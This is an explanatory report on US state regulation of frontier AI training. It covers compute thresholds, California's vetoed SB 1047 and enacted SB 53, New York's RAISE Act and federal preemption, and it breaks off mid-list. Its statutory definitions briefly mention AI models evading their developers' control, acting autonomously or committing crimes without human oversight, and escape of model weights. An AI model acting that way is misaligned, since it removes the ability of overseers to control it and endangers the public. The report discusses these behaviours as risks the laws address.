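# State Regulation of Frontier AI Model Training in the United States: Compute Thresholds, Remedies and the Conflict with Federal Policy

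## What the state laws regulate, and the terms they use

Frontier AI laws are state statutes that put duties on the handful of companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois also had such laws by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The laws mostly require disclosure. A covered company must publish its safety rules, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within a fixed time.

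A business that only buys or uses AI normally falls outside these laws. According to National Law Review (2026), buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a company under New York's developer rules. Most of the state laws and bills determine coverage first by how much computing a company used to train its model.

### Training, and why lawmakers count operations

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, usually in three stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning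 repeats the process on a much smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Pre-training once took nearly all of the computing, but developers have since put a growing share into reinforcement learning, so it matters whether a law counts all three stages or only the first.

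The laws count the total number of arithmetic operations performed over the whole of training. An operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. The total does not depend on the speed of the hardware, so a slow cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a month.

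For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of that total. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much, another four. Hence:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only a part of their parameters, and the idle ones add almost nothing to the count. Take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

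6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is over the line of 10^26 that most of the state laws use. A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on the same text, comes out far below it:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations

The smaller model would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The formula is an approximation, and it fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, where the model also uses operations to generate its attempts. A developer close to the threshold therefore needs records of the computation its machines actually performed. National Law Review advises companies to keep a memorandum of their computing assumptions, partly for this reason.

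A compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because a developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text before training starts, and so can know beforehand whether the law will apply. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, so a law that imposes duties earlier cannot rely on such tests. California put this reasoning into its statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in full. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the statute's definitions. It must consider whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing a new act.

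Compute is still a proxy for danger, and people disagree about how good a proxy it is. California's legislature partly acknowledged its limits in the statute's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The threshold began as a federal reporting rule. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general models that could also do serious harm (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, the security around the training process, who held the model weights,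 and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

The order left the Secretary to decide which models were large enough to be covered. Until the Secretary did so, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The 10^26 threshold therefore began as a placeholder, and section 4.2 contains no derivation of it.

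The same section also required reports on computing clusters, but it set that threshold by speed, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 percent of the maximum, a plausible rate for a large training run, it would take about four weeks. An outsider who knows the hardware and the length of a run can therefore estimate the total number of operations without knowing anything about the model, and can use that estimate to check a developer's figure.

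President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, gives formal notice of the revocation. State legislators still kept the order's number. California enacted SB 53 eight months later with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and New York's law also uses the phrase.

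### The definitions California and New York share

New York first passed a bill with different terms, then replaced it with a text close to California's. The New York State Senate's published version of the replacement repeats California's main definitions almost word for word.

Both start from the foundation model, which is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only reads X-rays would not qualify, however much computing its training took. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, although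 neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

A **frontier developer** is a person (which in law includes a company) that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company that starts a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of the run.

A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it, so a laboratory with little revenue of its own still counts as large if its parent company has enough. A firm with high revenue but no model above the compute threshold is not covered. A start-up that crosses the threshold but has little revenue is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish a basic report with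 each new model and report critical safety incidents (four kinds of event that the statutes list), but only large developers have the heavier duties.

The definition that takes the most care is **catastrophic risk**, because it has two parts and both must be present. The first is the scale of the harm: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The second is what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of three things:

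- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work with the model must contribute materially to the harm. The statute requires both a minimum scale of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the scale and the kinds of conduct as four alternatives. If a model gives bad dosage advice and sixty patients come to serious harm, the event falls outside the definition because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed an unsupervised crime or escaped control. A model that steals $10 million without supervision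 also falls outside it, because the harm is too small.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two states use the same definition.

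Most of a large developer's duties concern one document, the **frontier AI framework**. The statutes define it as the developer's documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The state prescribes the subjects the framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company, including the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. Because the company must comply with its framework, it violates the statute if it breaks its own published protocols.

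### How a state attorney general enforces a statute

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. Enforcement usually begins with a complaint, a news report, a company's own filing, or a tip from an employee. The office then investigates, and can generally demand documents and testimony. If it finds a violation, it may negotiate a settlement or file a civil action, in which a court decides whether the company broke the law and what it owes. The usual result under the frontier laws would be a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state. Damages, by contrast, compensate a victim, and an injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. In California only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, and New York's act creates no private right of action, so an individual cannot sue over a violation of it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney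 General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead enforcement of the state's law. Attorneys general can also use broad consumer protection laws, which both frontier statutes leave in place. They have generally relied on such laws in suits over harmful chatbot conversations, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

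### What preemption is

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Preemption is the displacement that follows. Congress can order it expressly, in a clause that names the state rules it overrides. Courts can also find it implied, where a company cannot obey both laws at once, where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or where federal regulation leaves no room for the states. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the powers that Congress has given it. This limit matters a good deal at present: Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that the main federal attempts of the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. (A separate doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, limits some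 state laws even where Congress has not acted.)

Floor preemption displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one, while ceiling preemption bars state rules on the subject whether they are weaker or stricter. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives 72 hours. A federal deadline of seven days would displace California's rule but not New York's if Congress set it as a floor, and would displace both if Congress set it as a ceiling.

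The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has now taken both forms. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, however strict those obligations were. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that turns the clause into a floor. The rewording would leave open who decides whether a state law is more protective, a judgment that is easy for a deadline and much harder for an audit rule.

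### The laws and bills on 4 December 2026

- California's SB 1047 (2024) never became law. The legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records.
- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened the portal where large frontier developers must register by that date.
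- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports.
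- Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It does not itself repeal any of them.
- The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of that draft, has not passed. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

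## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Beyond requiring disclosure, it would have imposed duties on developers starting before training and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

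### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed, applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer from average cloud prices when training began. No model had met the computing threshold by June 2024, when the most advanced had used roughly a tenth of the required amount, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

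The cost condition made the coverage depend on the price of computing. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour the run costs $139 million, and the model is covered. At $1.40 an hour the same run costs $97 million, and the model is not. In general:

effective threshold = the larger of T and ($100 million ÷ p)

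Here T is the number of operations in the bill's threshold and p is the price of one operation. As computing gets cheaper, the second term grows, and a developer can train a larger model without coming under the bill.

From 1 January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the bill's compute threshold every year by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider the computing used to train models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds and outside comments. If it adopted no regulation, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the threshold might need to fall if better data and designs made a 10^25 model dangerous, or rise if 10^26 models turned out to be harmless in a world that also had 10^28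 models.

However, the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. This left it very little room to extend coverage by lowering T. At the $2 an hour used in the example above, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Cutting T to 10^25 would therefore have added only models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because smaller runs cost less than $100 million (about $14 million at 10^25). According to the committee's analysis, the legislature might one day need to change the cost figure.

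Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million, took on the full duties of a developer under the bill. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy, which the bill called a "covered model derivative". The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could carry this responsibility. They cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had trained on 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the original training text. Someone else could therefore change a model's behavior with far less fine-tuning than would make them responsible for it.

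The definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. It includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although such cheap changes were the hard case. Other provisions would have filled part of the gap by requiring developers to plan for the risks of every kind of modification after training.

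### The harms the bill was meant to prevent

The developer's main duties all referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
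- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and its last category of harm was open-ended. SB 53 later set a casualty figure and dropped the open-ended category. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

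### Duties before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several duties before they began to train a covered model. One was to secure the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The timing makes sense for this duty in particular, since an intruder can copy the weights during training, months before any release.

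The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping training, the model itself and all derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. When deciding whether to shut down, it had to consider whether losing the model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 centered on the safety and security protocol, a written plan that the bill would have required the developer to adopt before training and then follow. The plan had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, in terms objective enough for an outsider to check compliance. It had to identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests addressed later modifications and the possibility that the model could be used to build another covered model. It also had to state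 the conditions for a full shutdown and the process for amending the plan. The developer had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the unredacted one on request.

An earlier version of the bill let developers avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it has not trained. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, which left every developer of a covered model with the same duties. The final bill required developers to have a testing procedure before training, but to record specific tests only before using or releasing the model.

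### Duties before release and afterwards

Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions, and any resulting harm, could be traced back to it.

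The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The prohibition covered use inside the company, so a laboratory would have needed to complete the assessment before having its unreleased model write production software or run its data centers.

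Afterwards the duties continued for as long as the model remained in use:

- From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted audit report, and give the Attorney General the full report on request.
- Within 30 days of first use or release, and every year after that, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance. It had to include an estimate of the harms the model might cause and of the risk that the protocol would be insufficient.
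- The developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, but only where the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations or dangerous models. This protection extended to contractors, and to warnings about models too small to be covered by the bill's other provisions.

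### Customer checks at computing clusters

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers. It defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to repeat the check before each further use on that scale, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

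The bill's customer checks resembled the "know your customer" checks that banks run. They would have given the state a second source of information, since a developer that hid a large training run would still have had to get the computing from somewhere. A company that used its own cluster only for its own models would have had no customer to identify, so the checks would have revealed little about the largest technology companies.

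### Penalties, injunctions and damages

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the main civil penalty applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

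A penalty tied to training cost is harder for a rich company to ignore than a fixed sum, but it bears no relation to the size of the harm. If a model trained for $100 million caused $500 million in damage, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $10 million, or 2 percent of the loss. The bill made up for this by also letting the Attorney General recover monetary damages and, under the state's ordinary rules, punitive damages. It voided contracts that shifted liability from the developer to its customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up to avoid paying. It preserved victims' existing claims under other laws. Penalties for cluster operators and auditors were smaller, at up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

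The bill set no such requirement of harm for injunctions. If a developer failed to publish a protocol and no harm followed, the Attorney General could not collect the percentage penalty but could still ask a court to order publication. Anthropic (2024), in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, called this authority narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was less worried. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that California courts already reserve injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill set no test of its own, so its practical reach would have depended on how strictly judges applied that rule.

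### What the August 2024 amendments removed

Wiener narrowed the bill on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the end of the perjury penalty, the new legal standard for developers, and the loss of the planned Frontier Model Division, a dedicated regulator. Calvin lists the other changes. The main ones were:

| Subject | Before the amendments | Enrolled text |
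|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Named court orders | Full shutdown; deletion of the model and its weights | Injunctions in general |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency with a nine-member board |
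| Fine-tuning test | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and more than $10 million |
| Safety protocol | Full copy to the regulator | Redacted copy to the public |
| Prices | Uniform public price schedule | No requirement |

The public would now have seen the protocols, a change that did not favor the developers. The base of the penalty had also changed since the June version, from the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, to the cost of the training compute alone. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August amendments, placed the result about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill.

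### The arguments over open weights

A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the shutdown duty would stop companies from releasing open weights, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. That objection no longer applied to the enrolled text, which limited the duty to models and derivatives in the developer's control. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a downloaded model had none of a developer's duties.

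The bill still posed a more serious difficulty for developers who published their models' weights. They would have had to judge the risk from derivatives as well as from their own models, and outsiders can cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model. Nor can a developer take the weights back if it later discovers a danger. The same model might therefore have been unlawful to publish but lawful to offer through the company's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Meta, which at the time published the weights of its leading models, had the most to lose. It told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and Google also raised concerns.

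The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies because it favored models built on an existing one over entirely new models. This argument has some merit for a well-funded newcomer that plans to spend $100 million on a training run, but little for ordinary start-ups, which the cost condition exempted from the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and the founder of the start-up World Labs, also opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm American innovation.

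### Liability for other people's misuse

The California Chamber of Commerce also wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer cannot foresee and block every misuse. The enrolled bill only partly adopted this position. A developer would have been liable for a harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled." Calvin argued that a developer had not materially enabled a crime if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help. But the criminal's intent would not by itself have excused a developer whose model had supplied a missing step in making a weapon.

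Anthropic saw this as a benefit. It argued that companies that train foundation models can reduce misuse by others, and that the bill gave them a reason to do so by tying their liability for foreseeable risks to the quality of their protocols. Wiener defended the choice of harms by telling KQED that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI models would make it easier for them.

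Much then depended on the meaning of "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law that requires people to act as a reasonable person would in the same position. The earlier phrase, "reasonable assurance", suggested a promise about the result, which is hard to give for a technology that behaves in unexpected ways. A developer that took reasonable care could still have a bad outcome without breaking the law. In judging a developer's care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how both compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison would have let the more careful laboratories raise the standard for the rest, though it might also have protected all developers from liability if the whole industry was lax. Anthropic was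 concerned more narrowly that auditors would have to assess compliance with "reasonable care" itself and might be distracted from the core safety measures.

### State or federal regulation

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that engineers and companies would leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill (*OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, Silicon Republic, 2024). He was broadly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board only as examples of work he thought the federal government should do.

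Several California members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, sided with OpenAI. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members acknowledged the August amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts.

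Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI statute by December 2026. Within five months of the letter, President Trump also revoked the executive order that OpenAI had offered as evidence of federal progress. Anthropic supported the amended bill cautiously. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, and it still objected to the customer checks and the short deadline for incident reports.

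Some groups thought Wiener had conceded too much. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure about AI training data, argued in Tech Policy Press that industry lobbying had left the bill too weak. The amendments support that complaint, because they removed the dedicated regulator and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. But the bill still banned unreasonably risky releases, required yearly audits and let the Attorney General seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

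### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

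The enrolled text supports Governor Newsom's point about small models. Developers would have had no duty to test a cheap model, however dangerous it was. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower compute threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The agency could not have added one by regulation either, because the $100 million training-cost condition would still have excluded such models.

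Newsom was less accurate about what happened to a model once the bill covered it. Size determined which developers had to assess their models, but whether they could release a model depended on the result, and so on the "actual risks" that he wanted the state to evaluate. Dropping the size condition altogether would have required many small developers to run the same tests, which is hard to reconcile with his concern, in the same passage, about curtailing innovation. A lower threshold for particular kinds of model would have addressed his objection with a much smaller burden on developers.

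Newsom's complaint about basic functions is partly fair. The bill would have required the protocol, audits and annual statements even if customers used the model only to summarize email. But the same model may also be able to plan a cyberattack, and a thief who steals its weights is not limited to the developer's intended use. Zvi Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that the state has no way to enforce rules on users once a developer has built an unsafe system. Rules for high-risk settings suit other harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical decision.

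Newsom also wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The bill required annual revisions to reflect technical developments and the scientific literature, but its initial compute threshold was the placeholder from the executive order.

Newsom did not adopt the opponents' broader case. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He chose Li, who had criticized the bill, to lead a group of researchers who would propose new guardrails. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed a year later, as enacting that group's recommendations. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and replaced the training-cost condition with a revenue test for its heavier duties. Newsom's signature suggests that he could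 accept a compute threshold in a law that mostly required disclosure, and that his objection in 2024 had as much to do with how heavy the duties were as with how the bill selected its models.

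## California's SB 53, in force since January 2026

Wiener's second bill, SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It contains no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on risky releases and no clause on damages. The experts whom Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047 considerably influenced this change.

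### The working group's report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group released a draft in March 2025 and the final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), on 17 June. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill.

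Its main concern is that developers know far more about their models than the public or the state does. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI companies to tobacco companies, which suppressed research into their products, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also cite an index that scored 14 leading developers on openness in 2024, with an average of 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing what the company did about them. They write that disclosure alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. Their remedy, "trust but verify", combines disclosure by developers with several ways of checking it, including outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents.

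The report said little about who should pay when a model causes harm. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. In one passage, the report did suggest that companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by having outsiders verify their disclosures.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the final report appeared. Its title then mentioned only a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers. In July he added the disclosure duties, and he ended a social media message about them with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In the report, Newsom's own advisers had supported a set of measures that did not depend on making developers pay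 for harm. The veto had also pushed Wiener away from liability, so the report was probably not his only reason for leaving it out.

"No liability" describes only what the bill adds to the law. The enacted text in AGORA's archive preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, but SB 53 does not make that case easier to win.

### What the legislature cut

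SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis dated 16 July, describes amendments that added independent audits and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By 11 September, when the staff wrote a second analysis under the same title (2025), most of the stricter provisions had been removed, a change the staff attributed to opponents' concerns.

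| Subject | Versions of summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only models above the compute threshold |
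| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees with certain safety duties |
| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last row is an exception because the lower casualty figure widened the law. The new revenue threshold exempted developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the main duties, but it also applied the basic reporting duties to developers below $100 million, which the July amendments would have left out altogether.

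The audit requirement was the most serious loss, because outside checks on whether companies follow their own rules were a large part of "verify". The committee had delayed the audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. Wiener has predicted that the requirement could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

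The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", including by adjusting the compute threshold, without a new act of the legislature. The office would still have needed one to bring in less wealthy developers or those well behind the frontier.

The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and labor unions, the University of California and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because it relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates", and argued that without such a law competition would tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programs.

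The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature did not grant this request, but the statute ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation. Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that the Consumer Technology Association urged a veto.

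The Office of Governor Newsom's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as one that would both protect the public and encourage innovation.

### The ten subjects of a framework

Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code contains most of the duties. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

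1. the use of national and international standards and of industry best practice;
2. the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses models against them;
3. the mitigations it applies in light of those assessments;
4. the review of assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
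5. the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updates to the framework, including how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. security for unreleased model weights;
8. the identification of critical safety incidents and the response to them;
9. internal governance to ensure that the company carries out these processes;
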